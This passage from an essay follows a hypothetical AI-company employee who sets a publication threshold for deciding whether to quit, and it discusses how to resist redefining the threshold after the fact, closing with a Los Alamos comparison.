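Each failure has its own consequence. If the method doesn't work, for example, Ruth has a reason to drop it but not to leave the company. She also saves six months' pay and keeps in touch with an evaluator so that she can afford to follow her plan.

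A year later her team has finished 12 results and published four. This could be bad luck, so her plan includes a second count. If the company published 60 percent of such work in the long run, and each decision were independent, she would see four or fewer out of 12 about 6 percent of the time, and five or fewer about 16 percent. She asks her manager to release more, and three months later the total is five out of 12, or 42 percent, so under her plan she should leave.

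### What if she moves the threshold?

One objection is that Ruth will redefine the test when she reaches it. Her manager points out that the company has privately shared three more results with other AI developers, and he says these should count because those developers are outside the company. Counting them would bring the total to eight out of 12, or 67 percent, and she could stay.

His argument is plausible enough to mislead her. She can test it by asking whether she would have accepted the definition in January, before she knew what conclusion it would lead to. She chose publication because she wanted outsiders to be able to check and use the work. She would not have called it a success if the company had shared all 12 results with one friendly competitor and nobody else, so she should reject the new definition and leave.

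But some revisions are justified. Suppose instead that two of the 12 results explain how to break into software that hospitals use, and that she hadn't foreseen findings of this kind. Publishing them this year would be reckless. If she leaves them out of the count, the company has published five of the remaining 10, which just meets her threshold. Her change to the definition is honest, but it reverses the answer, and to her it may feel no different from the manager's suggestion.

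So Ruth shouldn't decide alone. In January she could give the plan to a friend with no stake in the company, and agree that any change she makes to a definition after the count applies only to the following year unless the friend accepts it. The friend would probably allow the exception for the hospital software and refuse the one for private sharing. Ruth could also publish her red lines, though she may not want her employer to know exactly how much she will put up with.

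None of this can stop someone determined to stay. Ruth can choose a lenient friend, or stop sending him the figures. Rules can also be too rigid, since a threshold she set in January may rest on a poor guess about what matters. A review of her whole position would catch that mistake, but it would also give her another chance to talk herself into staying. The best compromise is probably for her to set a few strict red lines and use more judgement about the rest.

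A threshold is useful even if people can move it, because they have to notice that they have moved it. At Los Alamos, the reason for building the bomb changed from deterring Germany to informing the United Nations and then to ending the war with Japan, and nobody had to admit that an earlier reason had failed. If Wilson's group had written down why they were carrying on, someone could have pointed to that reason on 27 June, the day after the delegates signed the UN Charter, and asked why everyone was still working.
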